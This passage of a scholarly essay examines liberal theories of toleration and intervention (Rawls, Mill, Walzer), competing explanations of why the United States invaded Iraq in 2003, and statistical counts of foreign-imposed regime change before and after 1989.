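The philosophers Fernando Tesón and Kok-Chor Tan object that Rawls tolerates in other states what he would condemn in his own. (Tesón was responding to a shorter essay that Rawls (1993) published under the same title.) Rawls's domestic theory tolerates citizens' religious beliefs but does not let a religious majority reserve the courts for its own members. Kazanistan does this, yet Rawls asks liberal peoples to treat it as a member in good standing. A Christian who wants to be a judge in Kazanistan may be as able as one in Canada, and it is hard to see why a border should make her exclusion acceptable.

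Rawls answers by analogy that a liberal state can consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on some matters, although only the Catholic Church has a hierarchy. The analogy is weak because a Catholic who dislikes the hierarchy can leave the Church and keep her home, job and vote, while the Christian in Kazanistan would have to leave her country. Rawls requires hierarchical societies to allow and assist emigration. He compares this right to the right to marry, which also depends on someone else's consent, but the right to emigrate is of little use to a person whom no country will admit.

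His second original position does not help her either, because its parties represent peoples, and none of them speaks for an individual who disagrees with her rulers. Several philosophers had proposed a single original position for every person in the world, which would probably produce equal liberal rights for all. Rawls rejected this because he thought it assumed that only liberal societies can be acceptable. But a meeting of peoples is not neutral either, since it gives the Kazanistani government's view of justice more weight than the Christian's. The agreement of decent peoples also proves less than it seems to, because Rawls defined them as peaceful societies that honour human rights, so they naturally accept rules that require both.

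The best defence of Rawls separates what is unjust from what outsiders may do about it. He agrees that, by liberal principles, Kazanistan does not treat its members equally, but he denies that liberal governments may therefore punish it. Foreign governments lack the standing of a country's own police, and the people of Kazanistan already have courts, a government that must answer them, and a record of reform. Rawls adds that contempt from abroad causes resentment and may hinder change. Liberals who believe that their institutions are better should expect a decent people, treated with respect, to see their advantages eventually.

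This is a good argument against invading Kazanistan or imposing sanctions on it, but it is less convincing against milder policies. Rawls leaves liberal peoples free to criticise decent ones, but he thinks their governments should not offer subsidies to encourage decent peoples to become more liberal, though private citizens may. Suppose Canada offered to pay for new courts if Kazanistan let Christians serve as judges. Kazanistan could refuse the money and be no worse off, so the offer seems to do it no wrong. Tesón and Tan are more convincing on this point, since a government can choose not to invade a country without treating its unequal constitution as good enough.

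Rawls also has critics on the other side. Catherine Audard reports that cultural relativists such as John Gray find his theory too universal because it extends a liberal idea of justice to the whole world. They are right that liberals drafted the terms on which decent peoples join. But a relativist who rejects even Rawls's short list of human rights would have to tolerate slavery.

A more practical worry is that decent peoples may not exist. Some writers maintain that only democracies reliably protect even the rights on Rawls's list. Rawls does not dispute this, and says he is asking whether liberals should tolerate a decent people if there were one. If there are none, his account of decent peoples applies to no actual regime, even if liberals accept all of it.

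### Three invented regimes

These views are easier to compare when applied to three imaginary countries: a theocracy, a party state and a slave state, none of which threatens its neighbours. In the theocracy, clergy of the official faith hold every high office, but other faiths worship freely, and the clergy must consult councils that represent each faith and trade and must answer their complaints. In the party state, one party has ruled for fifty years. It feeds and houses the population, allows religious freedom, runs fair courts in ordinary cases and tortures nobody, but it bans other parties and consults no one. In the slave state, nine-tenths of the people elect the government and hold the rest as slaves.

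| Writer | Theocracy | Party state | Slave state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | No war, but moral support for those who seek freedom | The same, unless a foreign power keeps the party in office | No war, unless the slaves count as a people under a foreign yoke |
| Walzer | No war | No war | War is permissible |
| Luban | No war | No war | War is permissible if it is proportionate |
| Rawls | No sanctions or war, and full membership of the Society of Peoples | No sanctions or war, but no full membership | Persuasion and sanctions, then war if the abuses are grave and continue |

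Despite their disputes, none of these writers would support invading the theocracy or the party state as described, although Mill might have judged the theocracy too uncivilised for his rule against intervention to apply. According to Walzer, even Luban would not justify a war for the sake of democracy. Tesón and Tan would deny the theocracy the standing that Rawls gives it, but that alone would not commit them to war.

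Rawls would call the party state a benevolent absolutism, a society that honours human rights but gives its members no meaningful part in politics. It has a right to defend itself, and its respect for human rights rules out sanctions and force against it. Rawls would therefore treat it differently from the theocracy mainly by giving it a lower status. This may seem odd to a citizen who would rather live under an efficient party than under priests who consult the people.

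Mill hated slavery and praised Britain for using its influence against the slave trade, but his essay makes no exception for slavery as such. His usual reason for opposing intervention, that a people fit for freedom will win it themselves, does not work for slaves. An enslaved tenth of the population cannot defeat the other nine-tenths, however much it loves liberty. Walzer handles the case better by pointing out that slaves take no part in any process of self-determination, so slave-owners cannot invoke that process against someone who comes to free them.

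The philosophers disagree more if the party state begins to torture a few hundred dissidents every year. Walzer would probably still call this ordinary oppression and forbid an invasion. Rawls would have to call the country an outlaw state, against which other states could use sanctions and, if the abuses became grave enough, force. Luban could support intervention if it would do less harm than it prevented. Many real dictatorships are closer to this harsher party state than to Kazanistan, so liberal philosophers disagree most about the regimes that a powerful liberal state is most likely to face.

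### Whether the restraint depends on cost

Suppose a liberal state could remove any foreign government with no risk to itself and hardly any deaths. If it could also make the new freedom last, Mill's rule would lose most of its force, because he accepted that the case for intervening would then be conclusive. He could still say that people become better citizens by fighting for their liberty, but that is hard to justify to someone in a dictator's prison. Mill favors restraint because he expects intervention to fail, not because he fears rivals, so a state that became good at building democracies would no longer have that reason to hold back.

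Walzer would still expect restraint from a liberal state with unchecked power. In his Swedish chemical example, the chemical works perfectly and kills no one, and he still forbids its use. His presumption that a regime fits its people rests partly on how little foreigners know, so a state with excellent intelligence might claim to know that a particular regime does not fit. Walzer would answer that even well-informed foreigners have no right to decide how another country is governed by applying their own principles.

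Rawls would also forbid the state to coerce a decent people, however easily it could do so. He says that such a people's institutions deserve some respect in themselves, so the danger of error is not the only reason to leave them alone. He does not extend this principled toleration to outlaw states. He wants every society to become liberal or decent eventually, and he treats how to achieve this as a matter of political judgment about likely consequences. When a liberal state leaves a cruel but harmless dictatorship in place, it may do so mainly because intervention would require sacrifices or might fail. These reasons are likely to weaken as the state becomes more powerful.

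Much then depends on who decides that a regime is an outlaw. Walzer asked his critics this, and observed that in practice foreign officials would hold any licence to intervene. Rawls hopes that liberal and decent peoples will form a common opinion through bodies such as the United Nations, but he does not explain how they could stop a dominant state that preferred its own judgment. When Britain annexed Oudh, which Mill defended, it both judged how badly the kingdom was governed and gained the territory.

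## Whether the Iraq War was a liberal war

Saddam Hussein's Iraq came close to meeting Rawls's definition of an outlaw state. It had invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, and its forces had killed thousands of Iraqi Kurds with poison gas. A liberal could argue that the regime had lost its claim to toleration long before the United States and Britain overthrew it in 2003. But the same argument applied in the 1980s, when the United States helped Saddam against Iran, so his crimes do not explain the invasion. Mearsheimer attributes the invasion to liberalism. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023), a survey of twenty years of scholarship, quotes him calling the war "probably the best example" of post-Cold War liberal interventionism. His argument depends heavily on this case, because the other two policies he examines, enlarging NATO and the EU and engaging with China, involved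 no invasion.

### A war for primacy

In *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War*, Deudney and Ikenberry (2017) argue that the United States invaded to preserve its primacy, a dominance that no other state can challenge. They name Vice President Dick Cheney, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld and Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, as the war's principal architects. In 1992, when Cheney was secretary of defense, officials under Wolfowitz drafted a planning paper aimed at preventing any new rival from emerging.

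The Persian Gulf mattered to these men because it held about two-thirds of the world's recoverable oil. American allies depended on that oil even more than the United States did. Washington had protected the Gulf monarchies for decades without asking them to hold elections. Saddam threatened this arrangement. Sanctions had weakened him, but Iraq's oil would eventually pay for his recovery, so it seemed better to remove him while he was weak.

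Realists such as Mearsheimer, who opposed the war, believe that order comes from a balance of power. Deudney and Ikenberry point out that hegemonic realists believe it comes from one state's dominance. Hegemonic realists advise the dominant state to stop challengers early, to concentrate on the most important regions, and to fight in ways that impress everyone else. A quick victory in Iraq seemed likely to achieve all three aims. Deudney and Ikenberry add an older realist idea, that states are not safe without a common government once technology lets their enemies do them terrible harm. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed made this fear vivid. Cheney reportedly concluded that even a one per cent chance of terrorists obtaining a weapon of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological) had to be treated as a certainty.

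This argument shows that a realist could have wanted the war, but not that Cheney, Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz wanted it for realist reasons. Deudney and Ikenberry also exaggerate when they write that all three had publicly urged Saddam's overthrow for more than a decade. In 1994, Cheney was still defending the decision not to march on Baghdad. Hegemonic realism, as they describe it, holds that dominance is easier to maintain when weaker states share the leading state's principles. A liberal hegemon therefore has a realist reason to spread democracy, which makes realist and liberal motives hard to tell apart.

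They also claim that most liberal internationalists opposed the war, and that those who supported it were mainly worried about weapons and Iraq's defiance of the United Nations. A reviewer in *Roundtable 13-7* (Drieschova, Egeland and colleagues) argues that most American liberals supported the war while most European liberals opposed it. The October 2002 vote in Congress partly supports both claims. About 43 per cent of Democrats voted to authorise force, compared with 97 per cent of Republicans, but a majority of Senate Democrats voted in favour. Michael Walzer, who had supported the interventions in Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan, opposed this one. The split between American and European liberals suggests that liberal principles alone do not lead people to favour such a war. Mearsheimer could answer that Europeans lacked the power to crusade, but they could still have approved of an American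 crusade.

### A war to make an example of Iraq

In *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019), the political scientist Ahsan Butt argues that the United States fought mainly to show its strength. The September 11 attacks had humiliated it, and it wanted other states to be afraid to challenge it again. Butt calls this a "performative war" and compares it to the war that Sir Henry Bartle Frere, the British high commissioner, sought against the Zulus in 1879. Frere wanted to defeat them so that everyone else in southern Africa would learn to obey. Nothing the Zulus offered could have satisfied him, because only a victory would teach that lesson. In Butt's account, Afghanistan was too weak for its defeat in 2001 to show American strength, whereas Saddam had defied the United States for a decade.

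Butt has good evidence of what some officials thought. On the evening of 11 September, Rumsfeld said the United States needed to bomb something besides Afghanistan to prove it would not be pushed around. A week later his under-secretary, Douglas Feith, warned him that a limited attack might look like weakness. Butt also argues that the administration behaved strangely for a government afraid of Iraqi weapons. Between November 2002 and March 2003, UN inspectors made more than 700 visits to suspected sites and found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, yet the administration grew more impatient for war.

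In *Article Review Forum 110* (Rovner 2019), Richard Hanania finds Butt's theory plausible but sees no "smoking gun". Most of the best quotations supporting it come from Rumsfeld and his staff in September 2001, eighteen months before the invasion. They show what Bush's advisers wanted, but not why Bush agreed. The other reviewer, Jeremy Pressman, notes that Cheney, Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz had been complaining since the 1990s that Bill Clinton's foreign policy was too weak. He therefore doubts Butt's suggestion that Al Gore would also have invaded Iraq had he won the 2000 election.

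### Leffler's account of fear

In *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), the historian Melvyn Leffler concludes that Bush himself made the decision to invade, and only in early 2003, when he judged that threats had failed to make Saddam comply with the inspectors. Leffler interviewed many of the officials involved and checked their accounts against British records, captured Iraqi papers and the few American documents available. In his reply to critics in *Roundtable Review 15-6* (Costigliola, Casler and colleagues, 2023), he distinguishes Bush's motives from his goals. Bush wanted a more democratic Iraq to emerge if he invaded, but he invaded because he feared that Saddam would give weapons to terrorists, or would escape from sanctions, rebuild his arsenal and use it to limit American power in the region.

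The distinction between motives and goals is useful, because someone who flees a burning house may hope to find a nicer one without that hope being his reason for leaving. But Bush's second fear is very close to the concern for primacy that Deudney and Ikenberry describe, so the two accounts differ less than one would expect from their labels.

Leffler's critics think he trusts his witnesses too much. Richard Immerman, who has also written about Wolfowitz, chose not to interview him because he did not see how he could believe the answers. He says the book comes uncomfortably close to the history that policymakers want. Leffler replies that documents from the time support the interviews. James Lebovic makes a more telling objection when he asks why the administration, if it was so afraid of Iraq's weapons, did so little to secure the suspected stockpiles once its army was in the country.

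Butt's point about the inspections is less damaging to Leffler than it seems. According to Immerman, none of Bush's advisers doubted that the weapons existed, and someone certain of that would take a failure to find them as evidence that Saddam had hidden them well. That reasoning was bad, but it could have been sincere. Bush's final ultimatum, on 17 March 2003, is harder to explain. It demanded that Saddam and his sons leave Iraq, so disarmament alone would no longer have saved the regime. Leffler relies on British evidence that Bush had agreed the previous summer to forgo war if Saddam complied fully, though neither Bush nor Tony Blair expected him to.

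### Porter's reply and the Bush Doctrine

Deudney and Ikenberry list democracy among the administration's "rolling rationales", one it stressed more as the occupation went badly. Patrick Porter rejects this in *Iraq* (2018), a direct reply. He argues that plans to transform the region were central to the drive for war from the beginning, and that liberal ideas were not a "face-saving fiction" the invaders adopted after failing to find weapons. Like Mearsheimer, he thinks liberalism makes an unrestrained superpower reckless.

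Both sides can cite the Bush Doctrine because the name covers two ideas. One is a claimed right to preventive war, which means attacking a state because it may become dangerous later. The other is that democracy in the Middle East would remove the causes of terrorism. Mearsheimer mainly uses the name for the idea about democracy, while scholars who think security drove the war emphasise prevention. A government can hold one idea without the other, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 with no plans for elections in Iraq.

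Officials gave these reasons at different times:

| Date | Speaker | Reason given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 | Rumsfeld, in private | To show that the United States is "big and strong" | Butt |
| 30 September 2001 | Rumsfeld, in a memo to Bush | New regimes in Afghanistan and one or two other states would help to change policies elsewhere | Butt |
| 8 September 2002 | National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice, on television | Waiting for proof of Iraq's weapons could mean a nuclear attack | Stieb |
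| September 2002 | The administration, in its National Security Strategy | Freedom, democracy and free enterprise are the only lasting model of national success | Stieb |
| February 2003 | Bush, in a speech | Free and stable nations do not produce murderous ideologies | Stieb |
| **March 2003** | | **The invasion begins** | |
| 26 March 2003 | Blair, in a letter to Bush | A chance to define the world order after the Cold War | Butt |
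| After the fall of Baghdad, 2003 | Wolfowitz | Officials had settled on weapons as the one reason everyone could accept | Butt |
| January 2005 | Bush, in his second inaugural address | The promotion of democracy abroad | Jervis and colleagues |
| 2007 | George Tenet, former CIA director, in his memoir | Weapons were probably not the main cause; strategy, ideology and democratic change mattered too | Stieb |
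| 2010 | Bush, in his memoir | The September attacks had made the threat from Saddam intolerable | Stieb |

Porter is right that democracy was part of the public case before the invasion. Under Clinton, the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998 had already made it American policy to support Saddam's removal and the emergence of a democratic government, though it did not authorise an invasion. But this does not show that democracy was a central reason for the war. Rumsfeld's early private remarks are about power and deterrence, and Butt reports that the available pre-war documents refer more often to a "stable, law abiding Iraq" than to a democratic one. Scott McClellan, later Bush's press secretary, offers better evidence for Porter's view. He concluded that removing the supposed danger was mainly a means to the grander goal of a peaceful, democratic Middle East, though he was not one of the people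 who planned the war.

### Whether Bush meant what he said

In the collection by Jervis and colleagues, Jennifer Pitts calls the talk of democracy "thin and half-hearted". She suggests that the war protected oil supplies, enriched Cheney's associates, rallied voters behind a president whose election many considered illegitimate, and distracted them from his failure to heed warnings before the September 11 attacks. She also asks how a government that sent prisoners to Syria to be tortured could have been crusading for human rights.

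Mearsheimer has good answers to most of the claims about hidden motives. Iraq was not threatening the oil supply, and companies could have profited if Bush had improved relations with Saddam. Bush did not need a war to become popular, because his approval ratings were already high in early 2002. Mearsheimer's evidence that Bush was sincere is weaker. He cites Bush's speeches before the war and his second inaugural address, but politicians make speeches to persuade people, and by 2005 Bush needed a justification that did not depend on weapons of mass destruction, which no one had found.

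Pitts takes the thin planning for a democratic Iraq as a sign that Bush's advisers did not want one. Mearsheimer says they were overconfident because Hamid Karzai had become Afghanistan's leader within weeks of the Taliban's defeat and much of Eastern Europe had become democratic quickly after 1989. Hanania doubts that this explains Cheney or Rumsfeld, since nothing in their careers suggests they were so naive about other societies.

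A better explanation, from Leffler, is that Bush and Rumsfeld wanted different things. Bush believed that Iraqis would embrace freedom, but he left much of the planning to Rumsfeld, who did not care about promoting it and gave it little time or money. The poor planning is therefore evidence about Rumsfeld's priorities and Bush's management, but it is weak evidence about whether Bush was sincere. It does not favour the other explanations either, because a government that wanted secure weapons sites or a lasting display of strength also needed a plan for what to do after Baghdad fell.

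The occupation was more ambitious than the planning. The Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed Iraq for the first year or so, set out to remake the country's institutions. Liberties' *Iraq After Twenty Years* still calls Iraq a "struggling young democracy". But the evidence of American intentions is mixed even for the occupation. The occupiers first proposed to choose a transitional assembly through regional caucuses, while Iraq's leading Shia cleric, Ali al-Sistani, insisted on direct elections.

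### Which motives were necessary

The September 2001 attacks were almost certainly necessary for the war. The United States had been dominant and hostile to Saddam for a decade without invading, and Stieb reports that few scholars can imagine the war without the attacks. American dominance was necessary too, since occupying Iraq during the Cold War would have risked a clash with Moscow. Neither the attacks nor American dominance explains why the United States chose Iraq when North Korea had more advanced weapons programmes and Iran did more to sponsor terrorism. The reasons for choosing Iraq were mostly about security and primacy: it was weak, important to the Gulf, and an old enemy that many American officials thought they should have finished off in 1991.

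The belief that Iraq had forbidden weapons was probably necessary to win support for the war. Without it, Congress might have refused to authorise the war and Blair would have struggled to bring Britain into it. Leffler makes a good case that this belief was also Bush's main motive, although Rumsfeld seems to have wanted to demonstrate power as well.

Spreading democracy was the least necessary of the motives for the war. Muammar Gaddafi was a dictator like Saddam Hussein, but when he agreed to give up his weapons programmes in December 2003, the Bush administration moved towards normal relations and left him in power. The comparison is imperfect, because the American army was busy in Iraq by then. Still, a government that mainly wanted Arab democracies would have had little reason to reward him.

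Liberal beliefs may have had more influence on how difficult the war was expected to be. If Iraqis became democrats once Saddam was gone, the occupation would be short and easy. Bush might have hesitated if he had expected years of civil war, however much he feared Saddam. This optimism resembles the assumptions that Desch attributes to American liberals, and it could encourage a war fought for other reasons. But Rumsfeld did not need to believe in Iraqi democracy to expect a quick exit.

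On this evidence, the United States did not invade Iraq mainly for liberal reasons, though spreading democracy became one of its aims after Bush had decided to invade. That weakens Mearsheimer's best example of a state using force for liberal ends, but it should not reassure other governments much. A state that attacks to protect its primacy may tolerate an obedient dictator but not a defiant one, even if he has no weapons of mass destruction.

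New documents may not settle the dispute. In a letter to Bush of 11 October 2001, Blair wrote that they needed to "deal with Saddam" but could work out a strategy later. Leffler reads the letter as a sign that the two leaders were in no hurry to fight, while Butt thinks it shows they had already agreed on regime change. The archives may also lack the most useful record because, according to Inkstick's *The Iraq War Wasn't Simply a Mistake*, no options paper or National Security Council meeting ever addressed whether invading was a good idea.

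The best evidence would show Bush choosing between motives in private. If records from the winter of 2002–03 showed that he would have left a fully disarmed Saddam in power, Leffler's account would be much stronger. If they showed that he refused to consider leaving Saddam in power because other states would think America weak, that would support Butt. The strongest support for Porter and Mearsheimer would be proof that Bush turned down a friendly Iraqi general because he would not hold elections, even though the general could have kept order and destroyed any weapons.

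## What the counts of regime change show

The dispute over Iraq depends on what a few officials were thinking, which historians may never learn from the archives. Counting many cases partly avoids this problem. If liberal beliefs push states towards crusading, liberal states should impose governments on other countries more often than equally strong states with other beliefs do. If rivals restrain liberal states, the United States should have done this more often after the Cold War than during it.

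Several scholars have compiled lists that bear on these predictions, but they count different things. Owen's *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (2002) lists cases in which one state used force to promote institutions in another. Alexander Downes's *Catastrophic Success* (2021) lists leaders whom foreign states removed. O'Rourke counts American attempts, both open and secret, to replace governments during the Cold War. Kushi and Toft's *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (2023) lists American military interventions of every kind. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* counts the wars great powers fought and the years they spent fighting them.

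| Compiled by | Period | What counts as a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 1555–2000 | A state uses force to promote domestic institutions in another state | 198 |
| Downes | 1816–2008 | Foreign states remove a country's leader by force or coercion | 120 removals, in which foreign states took part 153 times |
| O'Rourke | 1947–1989 | The United States tries to replace a foreign government | 64 covert and 6 open attempts |
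| Kushi and Toft | 1776–2019 | The United States uses, threatens or displays armed force, openly or secretly | 392 |
| Monteiro | 1816–2011 | A great power fights a war against another state | 40 wars |

### Liberal and other states compared

In *The Ideas-Power Nexus*, Owen lists the states that imposed their institutions on others as including not only liberal democracies but also monarchies, fascist and communist states, and the Catholic and Protestant states of early modern Europe. The targets were usually already unstable and strategically important. In a later book, Owen found more than 200 cases since 1510. They cluster in three periods, which Haas (2012) gives in *Review Essay on John M. Owen* as 1520 to 1650, 1770 to 1850, and 1917 to the present. Hardly any liberal democracies existed during the first two periods.

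Liberal states could still be more likely than other states to impose institutions, because they were so rare for most of this period that they would account for few cases even if all of them had been eager to do so. A fair comparison would divide the number of cases for each type of government by the number of years such governments existed, and would match states of similar strength. Owen's definition also includes force that preserves institutions, so an army that saves an elected government from a coup counts the same as one that topples a king, though saving a government shows no intolerance of it.

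William Wohlforth, in the collection by Jervis and colleagues, points to revolutionary France, which changed its ideas but not its strength. France imposed compatible institutions on its neighbours as a republic and continued to do so under Napoleon's monarchy, which suggests that its ideology mattered less than its opportunity to impose them. However, Napoleon's armies took many of the revolution's laws abroad, so France's ideology may have changed less than its form of government.

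Downes's totals look worse for liberal states. *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure* (Swanson, 2022), a hostile review by an anti-war activist, lists the United States as taking part in 33 of the 120 removals, Britain and the Soviet Union in 16 each, Prussia or Germany in 14, France in 11, Guatemala in 8 and Austria in 7.

But these states had different amounts of time to act. The Soviet Union existed only from 1922 to 1991. If all 16 of its cases fall in that period, it removed a foreign leader about every four years, while the United States did so about every six years between 1816 and 2008. However, the United States could not project much power overseas for most of the nineteenth century. If all 33 of its cases came after 1898, it removed a foreign leader about every three years, more often than the Soviet Union.

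Guatemala imposed regime change eight times, though it was neither a great power nor, for most of that time, a liberal democracy. It was strong only in comparison with neighbours such as Honduras, which lost eight leaders to foreign intervention, more than any other country. Being much stronger than a neighbour seems to matter at least as much as being liberal.

Removing a leader also doesn't always impose a new kind of government. Downes and Jonathan Monten defined regime change in earlier work as "the forcible or coerced removal of the effective leader" of another state, according to a review from H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of diplomacy and security. In an essay reposted on Artepolitica, Downes estimates that about a fifth of regime changes restore an earlier ruler, as the United States did in Haiti in 1994. Belgium lost its leader four times, presumably because Germany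 overran it in both world wars and the Allies drove the Germans out each time. If so, the totals for Britain and the United States include liberations that few people would call intolerant.

### Whether American intervention increased after 1989

Owen found that states impose institutions mostly when they are insecure, so a state without rivals should do so less often. He also points to ideological conflict. Rulers fear that a rival ideology abroad will inspire rebels at home, and they expect governments that hold it to be hostile, so they hope to reduce both dangers by converting a neighbour. By this reasoning, the United States should have imposed institutions less often after the Soviet collapse, when it was safe and liberalism had no serious competitor. Haas agrees that a state confident in its own ideology has less reason to spread it by force, but he adds that this confidence frightens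 governments on the losing side.

Kushi and Toft's list of 392 American interventions suggests that intervention increased instead. Half of the cases took place between 1950 and 2019, and more than a quarter came after the Cold War. That makes at least 98 from 1990 to 2019, or about 3.3 a year, and at most 98 from 1950 to 1989, or about 2.5 a year. The rate rose by at least a third.

This gives Mearsheimer some support, but the figures count military interventions, not just regime changes. They include both a warship sent to deter an attack and the invasion of Iraq. Some of the increase may also come from better records of small operations in recent decades. The Military Intervention Project's *MIP Research* page reports that broader definitions and a wider search almost doubled the number of known cases. The locations do not suggest a worldwide crusade either. Responsible Statecraft (2022)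 reports that 34 per cent of the interventions since 1776 were in Latin America and the Caribbean, compared with 14 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa.

The change in time spent at war looks much larger. Monteiro calculates that the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 per cent. Great powers spent 16 per cent of their years at war during the Cold War and 18 per cent in the multipolar period before it.

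However, the Cold War figure is an average of the United States and the Soviet Union, which were at war for a combined 14 years in the 44 years from 1946 to 1989. If all 14 were American, the United States was at war for 32 per cent of that time. The true figure is probably close to this maximum, since the United States fought in both Korea and Vietnam. The share of time it spent at war therefore roughly doubled after 1989, whereas the published averages make it look as if it almost quadrupled.

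Nearly all of this increase came after September 2001. From 1990 to 2000 the United States fought only two wars against other states, over Kuwait in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999. It was therefore at war in two of eleven years, or 18 per cent, the same as the average for great powers before 1945. Mearsheimer could fairly object that this count leaves out Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia. But the United States already had no rivals in the 1990s, so their absence cannot explain why it fought so much more in the following decade. Fear after the September attacks explains the timing better, as one would expect from Owen's theory.

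Monteiro can explain the wars without referring to liberalism. A small state threatened by one of two great powers can ask the other for protection. When there is only one great power, small states on bad terms with it have to protect themselves, and their efforts to arm may provoke it to attack. Monteiro thinks this can happen even if the sole power only wants to preserve the status quo. He believes the United States mostly wanted to preserve it in the 1990s but tried to change the Middle East between 2001 and 2005.

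Monteiro is also cautious about his own figures, warning that the period since 1989 is too short to test theories about the distribution of power. In a reply to critics, he says that he was not comparing unipolarity with other arrangements. War also does not always bring regime change. Of the four wars the United States fought in the period he studied, only those in Afghanistan and Iraq overthrew the enemy government.

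### Attempts per year, open and secret

O'Rourke's list is the best for comparing regime change before and after 1989, because it includes attempts that failed and attempts that the United States tried to hide. She found six open attempts from 1947 to 1989, or about 0.14 a year.

Her list stops in 1989. The open attempts in the following years were Haiti in 1994, Afghanistan in 2001, Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011. Four attempts in the 22 years from 1990 to 2011 is a rate of 0.18 a year, an increase of about 30 per cent. If unipolarity lasted until 2017, as Mearsheimer says, the period is 28 years and the rate is 0.14 a year, which is no increase.

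Counting the 64 covert attempts that O'Rourke found raises the Cold War total from six to 70, and the rate to 1.63 a year. No comparable list exists for the years since. To match that rate from 1990 to 2011, the United States would have had to make 36 attempts, 32 of them covert in addition to the four open ones.

| | 1947–1989 | 1990–2011 | 1990–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 43 | 22 | 28 |
| Open attempts | 6 | 4 | 4 |
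| Open attempts per year | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Covert attempts | 64 | Unknown | Unknown |
| All attempts per year | 1.63 | At least 0.18 | At least 0.14 |
| Covert attempts needed to match the Cold War rate | – | 32 | 42 |

Some covert attempts from the later period are publicly known, such as the CIA's failed effort to organise a coup against Saddam Hussein in 1996. If there were five covert attempts between 1990 and 2011, the total rate of open and covert attempts would be 0.41 a year, a quarter of the Cold War rate. Counting only open attempts could suggest that the United States became slightly more inclined to change regimes after 1989, but including the known covert ones suggests that it became much less inclined to do so.

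The open rates also depend heavily on single cases. Without Haiti, which was a restoration, the rate from 1990 to 2011 falls to 0.14 a year. With Haiti included, counting the United States' December 1989 invasion of Panama in the later period would raise the rate to 0.23.

There have almost certainly been more covert attempts in recent years than the public record shows. Ryan Grauer, in the review collection by Rovner and colleagues, notes that classification long kept secret uses of force out of scholars' data. O'Rourke found her cases in archives, including documents that the government declassified at her request. Governments usually keep such files closed for decades, so historians know far more about what the CIA did in Albania in 1949 than anything it did in 2009. Leaks do not solve this problem, because while an operation that arms thousands of rebels is hard to hide, a payment to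 a few officers may stay secret for a long time, especially if the coup never happens.

This bias makes recent governments look more restrained than they were, but the number of attempts may also have fallen. Many Cold War operations targeted Soviet influence. In 1949 and 1950 alone, the United States began 15 covert operations to weaken the communist bloc, which no longer existed after 1991. Any fall would have been sudden, because the United States launched 16 covert operations in the last decade of the Cold War, slightly more than its average per decade over the whole Cold War.

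The collapse of the Soviet Union also made open force safer. Grauer points out that openly attacking one of Moscow's allies could have led to nuclear war. After 1991 the United States could invade some countries where it would previously have had to act covertly, so a rise in open attempts might reflect only a change of method.

The United States tried to replace foreign governments 70 times during the Cold War, even though the Soviet Union was there to check it. This counts against the expectation that a powerful rival protects other regimes. O'Rourke attributes these attempts to security rather than a wish to spread democracy, and some of the targets were democracies and American allies. That fits Mearsheimer's view that a liberal state with rivals acts like a realist. A rival may therefore change a liberal state's reasons for interfering without making it interfere less.

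### The regimes left alone

Lists of interventions leave out the governments that nobody tried to remove, and there were many more of these. If the world had an average of 40 dictatorships a year from 1990 to 2011, which is a low estimate, the United States had 880 chances to act over those 22 years, counting each dictatorship once a year. It openly acted against four dictatorships, or about one for every 220 chances.

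Some dictatorships were too dangerous to attack. Monteiro treats every nuclear power as able to deter the United States, which would rule out attacking China, North Korea and, at times, Pakistan. Most others had no such protection. Cuba lost its Soviet patron in 1991 and lies about 90 miles from Florida, but the United States kept up its embargo and did not invade. The United States also imposed sanctions on Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe but did not try to overthrow it by force.

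Mearsheimer can reply that no state has enough soldiers to free everyone at once, and that sanctions also serve liberal hegemony. But a liberal state with limited means still has to choose its targets, and opposition to dictatorship cannot explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not Zimbabwe, since both were dictatorships.

To explain such choices, O'Rourke argues that a state attempts regime change only if it has a lasting policy conflict with the target and can find a plausible alternative government. Friendly autocrats fail the first condition, and a hostile ruler who has crushed all opposition fails the second. In her early Cold War cases, the United States tried to overthrow communist rule in Albania and Ukraine. It did not try in Yugoslavia, which was no more liberal than Albania but was far more useful to the United States because its communist government had broken with Moscow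 in 1948.

Grauer accepts that these conditions fit her cases but objects that she does not say how long a conflict must last or how plausible an alternative must be. Without such limits, a scholar could make the conditions fit almost any case in hindsight. He also asks why a realist state should expect a new leader to behave differently when that leader would face the same neighbours and dangers. American officials evidently believed it mattered who governed, so ideas had some influence even if spreading democracy was not the aim.

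The United States left many dictatorships alone, which is strong evidence against the claim that it tried to convert as many countries as possible by force. It is much weaker evidence that the United States tolerated those regimes. It may have left Zimbabwe alone, for example, only because it thought an invasion was not worthwhile.

### What Mearsheimer's reply leaves to test

Mearsheimer answers that Owen's cases come from worlds with more than one great power, and the same answer applies to the Cold War attempts on O'Rourke's list. In the collection by Jervis and colleagues, he also distinguishes ordinary interference, which great powers have always practised with little regard for the target's ideology, from an attempt to make every state a liberal democracy.

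But he cannot set the Cold War aside altogether, because he claims that American policy changed when it ended, and to show that he has to compare the two periods. Since the number of open attempts barely rose and the number of covert ones is unknown, his best argument is that the purpose of American intervention changed.

Researchers could test this by recording what kind of government the United States tried to install each time. The overt interventions after 1989 seem to support Mearsheimer. Haiti, Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya all held elections afterward, whereas the covert operations in Iran, Guatemala and Chile during the Cold War led to dictatorships.

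But this comparison is between open operations and covert ones. The United States openly invaded the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983, and both countries held elections little more than a year later. A government that invades openly has to justify the result to its voters and allies, and elections help it do so whether or not it has rivals. The covert operations since 1989 would be a better test, because a state that really wanted to spread democracy would also try to bring elected governments to power when its role is secret.

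## Whether a dominant state without liberal aims is more restrained

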